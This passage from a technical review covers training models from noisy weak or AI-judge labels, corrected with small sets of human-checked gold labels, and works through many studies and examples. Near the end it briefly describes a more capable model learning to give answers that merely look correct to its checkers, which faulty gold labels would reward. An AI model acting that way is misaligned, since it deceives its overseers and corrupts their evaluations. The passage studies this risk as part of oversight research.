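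The difficulty of the training problems may affect what the model learns. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on easy problems strengthened internal features linked to short arithmetic steps, while training on hard problems strengthened features linked to filler phrases, which made the reasoning longer without adding computation.

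These results suggest that easy labels work well when the student can already nearly do the hard task, but are less reliable for teaching it something new.

### Judges trained on easy problems

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems might generalize to hard problems better than a model trained to solve easy problems. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They trained reward models to judge each step of a solution, using problems from levels 1 to 3, and then applied the models to levels 4 and 5.

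In one test, a model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a vote among them decided the final answer. Giving more weight to solutions that the judge rated highly beat a plain majority vote. The advantage was larger on the harder problems, even though the judge was trained without gold labels at those levels.

The researchers also used the judge as a reward for reinforcement learning. These are the accuracies of 7-billion-parameter models, in percent:

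| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all problems with the judge | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The last model beat the one fine-tuned on all levels, although it had no gold labels for hard problems. But most of its improvement over the model fine-tuned on levels 1 to 3 was on easy problems. It solved 23 more of the 238 easy test problems and only 3 more of the 262 hard ones. With a different training algorithm, adding hard problems scored by the judge lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%.

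The results on programming are more convincing. Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a judge on introductory problems. When the judge picked the best of 16 programs, the share of fully correct solutions rose from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview problems and from 0% to 3% on competition problems. A model trained on all levels scored 5.0% and 2.0% with one attempt per problem.

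More recent work supports using learned judges on problems that a simple program can't grade. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), models scored 43.4% after training with a learned judge on hard-to-verify problems and 41.2% after training with the judge on easy-to-verify problems. Training on the easy-to-verify problems with a rule-based checker gave 39.6%, even though the checker was given the correct answers and the judge was not. However, an answer that is hard for a program to verify may not be hard for a person to check.

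A judge can also be a linear probe trained to recognize true statements. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that probes trained only on easy examples did slightly worse on hard ones than probes trained on both. The probes trained only on easy examples still gave useful information when the model's own answers to hard problems were untruthful.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to make such probes fail. They trained one on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on harder tasks alongside methods that use no gold labels. When a mathematics prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, predictions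 from nearly all methods, including the probe, matched the speaker's politics more closely than the facts.

The probe did better at finding malicious computer commands, with an AUC of 0.87 using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though only 0.67 using an 8-billion-parameter one. But neither the probe nor the other methods could detect when a question had no factual answer. Their scores were about as extreme for political value judgments as for mathematics.

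The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues are judges of this kind too, and they also became less reliable on harder problems.

### Error rates estimated on easy answers

Suppose that all 400 of the expert's gold labels are on easy answers, with 200 correct and 200 incorrect. The weak model passes 180 of the correct ones and 20 of the incorrect ones, so the expert estimates both error rates at 10%. That is accurate for easy answers, but the weak model passes half of the incorrect hard ones:

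| Hard answers | According to the easy labels | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers that the weak model passes | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that a weak "correct" is right | 90% | 64% |
| Chance that a weak "incorrect" is right | 90% | 83% |

The correction can be worse than doing nothing. The weak model passes 70% of the hard answers, although only 50% are correct. Using the error rates from the easy answers, the expert would estimate the share of correct hard answers as

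(0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

The correction increases the overestimate from 20 points to 25. The corrected estimate has a 95% interval of about 71% to 79%, and adding more easy labels would only narrow it.

A student trained with this correction still accepts every hard answer that has any chance of being correct. If that chance is *q*, the weak model passes the answer at a rate of 0.5 + 0.4*q*. Forward correction fits the student's estimate *p* by setting 0.1 + 0.8*p* equal to that rate, which gives *p* = 0.5 + 0.5*q*. The corrected student is also more confident than the uncorrected one. If a hard answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, the corrected student gives it a 75% chance of being correct, compared with 70% for the uncorrected student.

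Someone who knows that the weak labels on hard answers are unreliable can give them less weight or leave them out, but the corrected figure of 90% makes them look reliable. If the expert assigns a 90% chance to every hard answer marked "correct", the average log loss is 0.89, which is worse than the 0.69 from ignoring the weak label and assigning 50%. Assigning the true figure of 64% gives 0.65.

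Recalibration fails in the same way. Platt scaling fitted to the easy answers would assign 0.90 to every "correct" label, whether the answer is easy or hard.

The expert can look for warning signs without checking any hard answers. The weak model passes 50% of easy answers and 70% of hard ones. Either the hard answers are more often correct, which would be surprising, or the weak model is more lenient with them.

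Another warning that the weak model may do worse on hard answers would be an error rate that rises with difficulty among the easy ones. Suppose the weak model passes 5% of the incorrect answers in the easier half of the trusted set and 15% in the harder half. With 100 incorrect answers in each half, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors. If the rate kept rising by 10 points per half, it would be 25% and then 35% in the two halves of the hard answers, or 30% on average. That is closer to the true rate of 50% than the trusted set's average of 10% is, but still well below it.

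### Cases that nobody can check

Researchers test these methods on hard questions with known answers, but hide the answers during training and use them only for scoring. They disagree about how well these tests predict performance on questions that nobody can answer.

Burns and colleagues argue that such tests allow useful progress today, before models surpass their human supervisors. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay by one of the team, describes the aim as training a model on questions people can answer so that it also answers truthfully the ones they can't. This could work because a strong model may already represent whether a statement is true, so the labels only have to identify that representation. If the representation is the same for easy and hard questions, labels on easy questions should be enough. Hase and colleagues' success with ten examples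 fits this view.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026) object that nobody can directly measure how well a model generalizes to a task unless they can evaluate its performance on that task. In one of their examples, developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, predicting their results accurately is little evidence that the AI can design good experiments. They think researchers could either understand generalization well enough to predict it or find better ways to evaluate the hard task, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge.

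Canavan and colleagues take a position in between. They think standard benchmarks lack complications that real tasks are likely to have, such as misleading features or questions without an answer, and so make methods look too good. They recommend harsher tests, but warn that a method could pass these and still fail in use, and that nobody might notice until the consequences were severe.

The objection is hard to answer because the hard questions with known answers are the ones somebody managed to solve, not a random sample. Suppose the expert can settle every hard proof except those with the subtle algebra slip. The weak model passes 90% of the proofs with the slip but only 10% of the other incorrect proofs, the same rate as for easy answers. A test on the settled proofs would suggest that the easy error rates carry over perfectly, because it would leave out the proofs with the slip. Tests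 with known answers can therefore show that a method fails, but a good result applies only to the kinds of mistakes that people can find. Hase and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to questions such as unsolved scientific problems.

Better stand-ins can narrow the gap. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, so non-experts can supervise and experts can check the results. They also suggest research questions that were settled only after the model's training data ended. Both options still depend on someone having found the answer.

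### What a few hard labels would buy

Suppose a gold label takes the expert ten times as long on a hard answer as on an easy one. The expert could label 200 easy answers instead of 400 and use the time saved to label 20 hard ones. The standard error of each error rate on easy answers would rise only from about 2 points to 3.

The expert could use the 20 hard labels to check randomly chosen hard answers that the weak model marked "correct". If these marks were 90% reliable, about two would be wrong. At the true reliability of 64%, about seven would be wrong. If the expert rejects the 90% figure after finding five or more errors, the chance of detecting the problem is 89% and the chance of a false alarm is 4%.

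Correcting the error takes more labels than detecting it. If the expert spent the whole budget checking 40 random hard answers, about 20 of them would be incorrect, and the estimated pass rate for incorrect hard answers would have a standard error of 11 points. Assuming the expert knew the error rate for correct answers, the corrected student would accept hard answers whose chance of being correct was above some threshold. That threshold would be 36% if the estimate were one standard error too low and 64% if it were one standard error too high. The ideal threshold is 50%, and the easy error rates gave a threshold of 0%, so even this rough estimate would be a large improvement.

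The expert also needs to label some hard cases to test the finished student. With 40 of them, an accuracy near 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the test would reveal only a serious failure. For training, labeling easy cases may be a better use of the expert's time, at least if the student already has most of the necessary knowledge.

The expert should draw the hard answers at random and record any they can't settle. Suppose the expert checks 20 hard answers marked "correct" and finds 10 right and 5 wrong, but can't decide about the other 5. Leaving those 5 out would give a reliability of 67%. Counting them all as wrong gives 50%, and counting them all as right gives 75%, so the sample supports only a range from 50% to 75%, even before allowing for sampling error.

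## Correcting an AI judge's preferences with human-checked pairs

The weak model in the running example judges one answer at a time. Developers training chat models more often use preference labels, which record the better of two replies to the same prompt. These labels suit tasks such as summarizing, where no reply is simply correct.

One way to use them is to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. Training adjusts the scores to fit the formula

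P(A is better than B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

so a lead of 1.1 for A means a 75% chance that A is better. The chat model then learns by reinforcement learning to write replies with high scores. Direct preference optimization applies the same formula without a reward model. A reply's score is a constant times the log of how much more probable the reply has become since training began, so the chat model learns directly to favor the better reply.

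AI judges now supply many preference labels because people are slower and more expensive. Human labeling is also harder when only a company's own experts are allowed to see its data, as *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) points out. Here the trusted set consists of pairs that people have checked, and the weak labels are the judge's verdicts on the rest.

### How far people agree

Human preferences are rarely as reliable as a checked calculation. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports that two people agree on only 64.6% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations. Suppose that every pair has a true label and that each person gives it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.646 when *a* is 0.77. A majority vote would be right 87% of the time with three people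 and 92% with five. Majority voting helps less if annotators make the same mistakes, and some pairs may have no true label because people want different things.

Errors in the human labels make a judge look worse than it is. If the judge is wrong on 25% of pairs and one person is independently wrong on 23%, they disagree on 0.25 × 0.77 + 0.75 × 0.23 = 36.5% of pairs. Measured against the majority vote of five such people, the judge would still appear to be wrong on 29% of pairs. Given the human error rate, the same equation can be solved for the judge's true error rate: (0.365 − 0.23)/(1 − 2 × 0.23) = 0.25.

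### Correcting for a constant flip rate

Suppose an AI judge has compared 20,000 pairs, and people check 400 random ones carefully enough to treat their labels as gold. They disagree with the judge on 100 of the 400. The estimated flip rate ε, the share of preferences the judge gets backwards, is 25%, with a standard error of about 2 points.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss on each pair with

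[(1 − ε) × loss for the stated preference − ε × loss for its reverse]/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.25, the judge's stated preference gets a weight of 1.5 and the reverse preference gets a weight of −0.5. This is backward correction with the same error rate for both classes, so the judge's errors again cancel on average. The correction works for reward models as well as for direct preference optimization.

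A common alternative, the conservative loss, uses weights of 0.75 and +0.25, which amounts to softening the labels. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model toward the stated preference:

| Model's confidence in the stated preference | Ordinary loss | Robust loss | Conservative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.24 |

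The robust loss keeps increasing the model's confidence in each label, even when the label is wrong, so it has the same weakness as backward correction when the model can memorize its training labels. The conservative loss lowers that confidence once it exceeds 75%.

If people always prefer A in some kind of pair and 25% of the labels are flipped, a model trained on unlimited data would give A a probability of 75% with the ordinary loss, 62.5% with the conservative loss, and nearly 100% with the robust loss. All three rank A first. But the robust loss needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as training on clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 4 times as many at a flip rate of 25% and 25 times as many at 40%.

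Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by reversing 40% of the labels at random and training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. With the robust loss, the reviews scored an average of 0.99 on a sentiment classifier, the same as with clean labels. The average was 0.88 with the ordinary loss and 0.83 with the conservative one. The gains were smaller on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The true flip rate in that dataset is unknown, and they assumed it was 10%. The robust loss improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate by 51%, and the ordinary loss improved it by 46%.

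In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used a separate reward model to score Llama-3-8B, which did worse with the robust loss than with the ordinary loss on all four of their preference datasets. On HH-RLHF, for example, it scored 4.2 with the robust loss and 6.0 with the ordinary loss. They had no verified labels for measuring the flip rate, so setting it poorly may explain part of the gap.

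Softer labels can also help in practice. Galatolo and Beloucif trained their smallest model on a probe's labels and compared it with one trained on 50,000 original labels. The probe-labeled model lost 63% of the comparisons when trained with the ordinary loss, but only 33% when trained with the conservative loss at ε = 0.4. The expert should therefore try both losses and compare the results on held-out gold pairs.

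### A judge that favors longer replies

Suppose that the longer reply is better in half of the 400 checked pairs. The judge is wrong 10% of the time when the better reply is longer, and 40% of the time when it is shorter:

| | Judge picks the longer reply | Judge picks the shorter reply |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply is better | 180 | 20 |
| Shorter reply is better | 80 | 120 |

The judge is still wrong on 100 of 400 pairs, an overall flip rate of 25%. But it picks the longer reply 65% of the time, when the longer reply is better only half the time.

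Suppose the longer reply is better with probability *q* in some kind of pair, and the judge picks it at a rate of 0.4 + 0.5*q*. A model trained with the ordinary loss learns this rate, so it prefers the longer reply whenever *q* is above 20%. The robust loss changes the learned probability to 0.3 + *q*, which keeps the same threshold but strengthens the bias. When the two replies are equally likely to be better, the model gives the longer one a 65% chance with the ordinary loss and 80% with the robust loss, and the longer reply's lead in score rises from 0.62 to 1.39.

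A transition matrix with "longer is better" and "shorter is better" as its classes fixes this example:

| Judge's pick | Weight on the loss for "longer" | Weight on the loss for "shorter" |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Shorter reply | −0.8 | 1.8 |

Verdicts in favor of shorter replies now count for more, because they are more often right. Even 60 checked pairs are enough to detect the bias, since the two error rates differ by 30 points and the standard error of that difference is about 10 points with 60 pairs, compared with 4 points with 400. Correcting the bias fully may take more pairs, because a real judge's bias probably also depends on how much longer the reply is.

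Judges can also favor a reply for its style or position, which causes label errors in the same way. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels the position bias but may leave other biases. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse reply looks better. The judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time, and only 45.6% after averaging over both orders, because the position bias had been masking some of the length bias. On the easy part, the median judge was 89% accurate.

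At 45.6% accuracy, the flip rate is 54.4%, so the robust loss gives the stated preference a weight of −5.2 and its reverse a weight of 6.2. This would reverse every label, including the correct ones, and greatly amplify the noise.

### Correct averages from wrong labels

Judges also compare finished models, which requires only that their verdicts be right on average. Suppose the judge with the length bias compares two equally good chat models, each of which writes the longer reply half the time. The judge's mistakes cancel, and each model correctly wins 50% of the comparisons. But a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, and a chat model trained on them would learn to write longer replies.

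If one model always writes the longer reply, the judge gives it a win rate of 65%, which is 15 points too high. The prediction-powered correction described earlier would remove this bias from the win rate, but it would not identify which verdicts are wrong, so the training labels would not change.

### Finding the wrong verdicts

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, use human checks to decide which individual verdicts to reverse. The method has four steps:

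1. Run both replies through a frozen reward model, and subtract the features of the judge's loser from those of its winner.
2. Train a small network on the checked pairs to predict from this difference whether the judge is right.
3. Adjust the predictions for uncertain pairs toward those of similar pairs, especially checked ones.
4. Ask people to check more of the uncertain pairs, then repeat.

The table shows label accuracy on coding questions, in percent. The baselines are standard classifiers and label propagation, a simpler way of spreading labels to similar examples.

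| Judge | Pairs | Judge alone | Best baseline | Pairs checked for baselines | AURA | Pairs checked for AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2,949 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 590 | 67.2 | about 101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,884 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 1,777 | 77.7 | about 279 |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, AURA produced about 97 more correct labels after people checked about 101 pairs. If the accuracy figure includes those pairs, people's corrections could account for much of the gain. With Qwen, the gain was about 2,100 labels, far more than people checked. Qwen's verdicts were barely better than chance, so much of the useful information probably came from the frozen reward model. The comparison has no baseline that uses the reward model's preferences alone, so it is unclear how much the human checks added. Qwen's results also varied by almost 10 points between runs.

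With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA raised the accuracy of the labels from the judge's own 63.6% to 66.9%, or to 66.4% when people checked randomly chosen pairs. Without the part of step 3 that carries evidence from checked pairs to uncertain ones, accuracy fell to 53%, below the judge's own. Zhang and colleagues don't report the performance of a model trained on the labels.

Mukherjee and Sitaram instead train a small probe on the judge's internal activations, using human labels. The benefit depends on how well length alone predicts the human label. These are accuracies on five of their eight benchmarks, in percent, averaged over 50 judges:

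| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68 | 84 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 46 | 76 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 70 | 74 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 55 | 54 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58 | 56 |

The probe does more than measure length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 61% on LLMBar, compared with 50% when they shuffled the labels.

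They also used the probe's labels for direct preference optimization. On LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 46% accuracy on 80 test pairs when trained on the judge's verdicts, 79% when trained on the probe's labels and 83% when trained on human labels. But always choosing the shorter reply is right 80% of the time on this benchmark, so the model may have learned little more than to prefer shorter replies. On RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were more accurate, the figures were 91%, 93% and 96%.

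The same human labels may improve accuracy more if the expert uses them to fine-tune the judge instead of training a probe. In one comparison, the probe raised average accuracy from 55% to 63%, while LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 72%. But in another, with 3,349 human labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge, a probe raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, while fine-tuning all of the judge's weights with a standard recipe lowered it to 66%.

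Galatolo and Beloucif's probe reads the chat model itself rather than a separate judge. On HH-RLHF, none of the five chat models they tried picked the better reply more than 51% of the time when asked directly, and every probe did better than that. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the largest model was right 90% of the time when asked, so the expert should test how well the model judges when asked directly before building a probe.

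They also found that ordinary alignment training can remove the information a probe needs. On PRISM, which collects preferences from people in many countries, a pretrained model's activations separated preferred replies from rejected ones, but the aligned version's activations barely separated them. For groups whose preferences differ from those in the usual training data, it may therefore be better to train the probe on a pretrained model's activations.

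The researchers describe IPO, a variant of direct preference optimization with a squared-error loss, as the method most robust to the probe's mistakes. But in nine of ten cases on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on the probe's labels lost more than half of their comparisons with models trained on random labels. A good result with IPO is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good. With ordinary direct preference optimization, models trained on the probe's labels beat or tied with those trained on random labels more than half the time in nine of ten cases.

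### From human-checked pairs to millions

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human checks with AI judges on a much larger scale. They began with an existing set of 80,000 preference pairs and built up about a million over eight rounds, with labels from both people and language models. Each round had three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the language models' labels, and test it on the human-checked pairs.
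2. Find unlabeled pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

A second stage needed no further human work. The pipeline kept a pair if the reward model's preference matched the existing label; otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The pipeline also filtered pairs using a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. In total, it kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, a 70-billion-parameter model.

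In a test of the first round, filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-checked examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the models without examples.

Human labels helped more when annotators checked the pairs more carefully. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Giving annotators notes on what a good reply to each prompt needed increased the gain to 1.1 points. A strict protocol, in which they also had to look up facts and have a language model run any code, increased it to 3.2. An expert with a limited budget may therefore do better to check fewer pairs thoroughly.

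### Removing suspect labels or reversing them

Once a method has flagged a preference as doubtful, the developer can remove the pair or reverse its label. Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods, none of which uses a trusted set. The table shows the average reward of Llama-3-8B after training on data cleaned either by a majority vote of six reward models or by GPT-4o alone.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Vote, removed | Vote, reversed | GPT-4o, removed | GPT-4o, reversed |
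|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.99 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 5.30 |

Removing the flagged pairs beat reversing their labels in every comparison here, though not for all of the other methods. The vote also beat the single judge whenever the developer removed the flagged pairs. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many vague prompts, such as a bare greeting, that neither reply could answer very well. Reversing the label doesn't fix such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were already right.

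Liu and colleagues had more success with reversal. Adding reversed pairs from their discarded data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Their pipeline may have been better at identifying backwards labels because human-checked examples guided it.

A few gold labels can show whether to reverse the flagged labels. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, reversing them all makes them 60% accurate, which is worse than the judge's labels overall, at 75%. If 90% are wrong, reversing them makes them 90% accurate, which is better than the rest of the pool. Checking 40 random flagged pairs would be enough to tell these cases apart.

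### Sending selected pairs to people

If the judge is wrong on 25% of pairs, having people check a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of the labels. Xu and colleagues therefore choose which pairs to send to people. They train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its predictions agree with each label. They automatically reverse the labels that strongly disagree with the predictions, and have people check the pairs ranked just above those, where the disagreement is weaker.

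The next reward model trains on the human-checked pairs, each repeated four times, and on the pairs with the strongest agreement. After several rounds, humans had labeled 6% of HH-RLHF, or roughly 9,700 pairs, and the reward model's accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On a set of summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having humans check the same number of randomly chosen pairs brought only marginal gains.

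Targeting the human checks did not produce this improvement on its own. In a test with GPT-4o mini's labels on HH-RLHF, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. When the researchers still targeted the checks but stopped repeating the checked pairs and dropping doubtful ones, accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% with no human checks. The random baseline apparently also lacked these two steps, so comparing the full method with it probably exaggerates the value of targeting.

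Xu and colleagues also altered the human labels before the experiments. They trained a reward model on the original HH-RLHF annotations and reversed the 25% of labels that contradicted its predictions. They then used the altered labels both as the human checks and as the correct answers for scoring. This removed many of the preferences that are hard for a reward model to learn, so accuracy near 90% doesn't mean that the method matches people's judgments 90% of the time. They defend the change by showing that chat models trained on the altered labels had a higher win rate, 55.7% compared with 51.0%.

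Checking only the most doubtful pairs doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the judge is wrong overall. If people can check 400 pairs, an expert could pick 100 at random to estimate that rate, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and then pick the 300 most doubtful of the rest.

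## When the trusted set cannot be trusted

Every method so far treats the gold labels as correct. If some of them are wrong, or if there are too few, a correction can make the student worse. Random mistakes in the gold labels usually do limited damage. Mistakes that the checkers share with the weak supervisor are much more serious, because they cannot be detected from the labels.

### Too few gold labels

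In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues tested Gold Loss Correction on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These are the error rates in percent, averaged over all noise levels:

| Images trusted | Gold only | Uniform noise, uncorrected | Uniform noise, corrected | Flips, uncorrected | Flips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.4 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 51.0 | 19.4 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 51.0 | 21.7 |
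| 5% | 24.3 | 25.5 | 2.8 | 51.0 | 2.2 |

With uniform noise and 1% of the images trusted, correction made the results worse. If the researchers used the standard training set of about 73,000 images, 1% is roughly 73 trusted labels per digit, not far below the 120 per class that the expert has for fitting. With flip noise, where correction matters most, it more than halved the error even when only 0.1% of the images were trusted.

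This was the only setting in the paper where Gold Loss Correction did worse than no correction, and chance may explain part of the result. The method that estimates its matrix without gold labels also improved, from 26.2 to 15.0, as the trusted share rose from 0.1% to 5%. A few more clean training labels seem unlikely to explain such a large change, so the results may vary by several points between runs.

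Some classes may have no gold labels. A class that makes up 0.25% of the pool has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 400. If it is absent, its row of the transition matrix is undefined. With learned weights, the class may disappear from training, because every trusted example that resembles its members belongs to another class and lowers their weights. The expert can check for classes without gold labels before training and leave their weak labels uncorrected and at full weight.

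A trusted set can also become effectively too small if it is reused too often. The sign is that the student does much better on the trusted labels used for fitting than on held-out ones. By then, the learned weights may also have stopped filtering out bad labels.

The expert can test whether the trusted set is large enough by using cross-fitting to compare students trained with and without the correction. If the correction doesn't clearly improve the students, skipping it is safer.

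### Random mistakes in the gold labels

The table shows how two kinds of expert mistake affect the running example. In the second row, the expert mislabels a random 5% of each class. In the third, the expert accepts 30 of the 60 incorrect answers that the weak model accepted, and makes no other mistakes. A student trained with forward correction accepts an answer when its true chance of being correct is above the value in the last column.

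| Gold labels | Gold "correct" answers passed | Gold "incorrect" answers passed | Weak model's apparent accuracy | Student accepts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 90% | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| 5% wrong at random | 87% | 33% | 77% | 50% |
| 30 shared mistakes | 91% | 18% | 87.5% | 41% |

Random mistakes in the trusted labels make the weak model look slightly worse than it is. The two pass rates move toward each other by the same amount, so the student's threshold stays at 50%.

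Errors in the trusted labels do more damage when one class is rare. Suppose that only 20 of the 400 answers are incorrect. Mislabeling 5% of each class moves one incorrect answer into the "correct" group and 19 correct answers into the "incorrect" group. Half of the 38 answers labeled "incorrect" are actually correct, and the estimated pass rate for incorrect answers rises from 30% to 60%.

Learned weights can also tolerate a good deal of random error in the trusted labels. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, trained Meta-Weight-Net with 1,000 trusted images whose labels were corrupted too. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, its accuracy was 70.4% with clean trusted labels and 63.0% with noisy ones, compared with 51.1% for uncorrected training. Using absolute error instead of log loss on the noisy trusted labels raised accuracy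 to 70.8%.

Absolute error helps because its values for all the possible labels of an image add up to a constant, so a label drawn at random has no effect on the weights on average. Wrong labels therefore only shrink the average gradient. With two classes and 5% of the labels flipped, it shrinks by 10%. This is guaranteed when errors are spread evenly over the other classes, but not when they turn one class into one particular other class, although Ghosh and Lan found little loss of accuracy in that case either.

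Label errors are less likely to average out in a smaller trusted set. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave Meta-Weight-Net 100 trusted images from CIFAR-10. Mislabeling 20 of them lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 81.8%, still above the 70.0% reached without correction.

Independent double labeling protects well against random mistakes. Two experts who are each wrong on a random 5% of answers will disagree on about 9.5%, or 38 of the 400. If they settle those cases correctly, about one wrong label remains, where both made the same mistake. Their disagreement rate can also be used to estimate how often each one errs.

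Measuring a set's error rate precisely takes more work. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, a 2026 paper on label audits, about 8% of the image labels in one set were wrong, and estimating that rate to within 2 percentage points took about 1,400 to 1,500 checks. A sample of fixed size would need roughly 700, but the paper's method lets auditors look at the result after every check and stop when they like.

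Agreement between annotators shows only that they apply the same standard. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, so both sets would have qualified as gold labels under a check for annotator noise.

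### Mistakes shared with the weak supervisor

The 30 shared mistakes make the weak model look more accurate than it is, and its pass rate for incorrect answers appears to be 18% instead of 30%. Checking the faulty matrix against the pool doesn't reveal the error, because the matrix correctly predicts that the weak model will pass 60% of all answers.

The faulty matrix still helps in one respect, because it raises the student's threshold from one third to 41%. But methods that use the content of each answer can learn the expert's mistake. Suppose that all 30 mislabeled answers contain the subtle algebra slip. The trusted set has 50 answers with the slip, so 60% of their gold labels would be wrong. A rewriter would learn to mark such answers "correct", a trust function would learn to trust the weak model's labels on them, and learned weights would favor the wrong labels. More gold labels from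 the same expert would reinforce these errors.

The final test would also be misleading, because it would rank a worse student above a perfect one. A student that judged all 400 answers correctly would score 92.5% against these gold labels, while one that copied the expert's mistakes would score 100%.

Errors in the gold labels are a serious problem when the model being supervised is more capable than its checkers. On ordinary tasks, a better expert can usually find the mistakes. When the student is more capable than any available expert, the errors left after careful checking are ones people can't see, and a weaker model may well miss them for the same reasons. A capable student could learn to tell correct answers from answers that only look correct to the checker, and faulty gold labels would reward it for giving the latter. Gold labels can also penalize good answers, as they did with some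 chess moves.

Some evidence suggests that people and models make similar mistakes. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave language models 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had answered. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer about 49 to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among three wrong options. In *CulturalRiddles*, a 2026 benchmark of riddles, when two AI judges disagreed about an answer, human graders also disagreed 27% of the time, over eight times the rate for other answers. So people and models tend to have trouble with the same answers. Neither result shows how often experts and models accept the same wrong answer, which is hard to measure without a source more reliable than the experts.

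Adding more AI judges is not a reliable substitute for that source. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on preference pairs. Each was 91 to 93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. For *n* judges, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

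n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is only 1.4 for these three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, also found that more accurate models have more similar errors.

However, wrong gold labels can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 4% of the gold labels are wrong, and that all three judges are right on those pairs and make independent errors on the rest. If each judge appears to be 92% accurate, the correlation between their apparent errors will be almost 0.5. When several strong models contradict a gold label, someone has to look at the example to find out whether the label or the models are wrong.

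### How often experts are wrong

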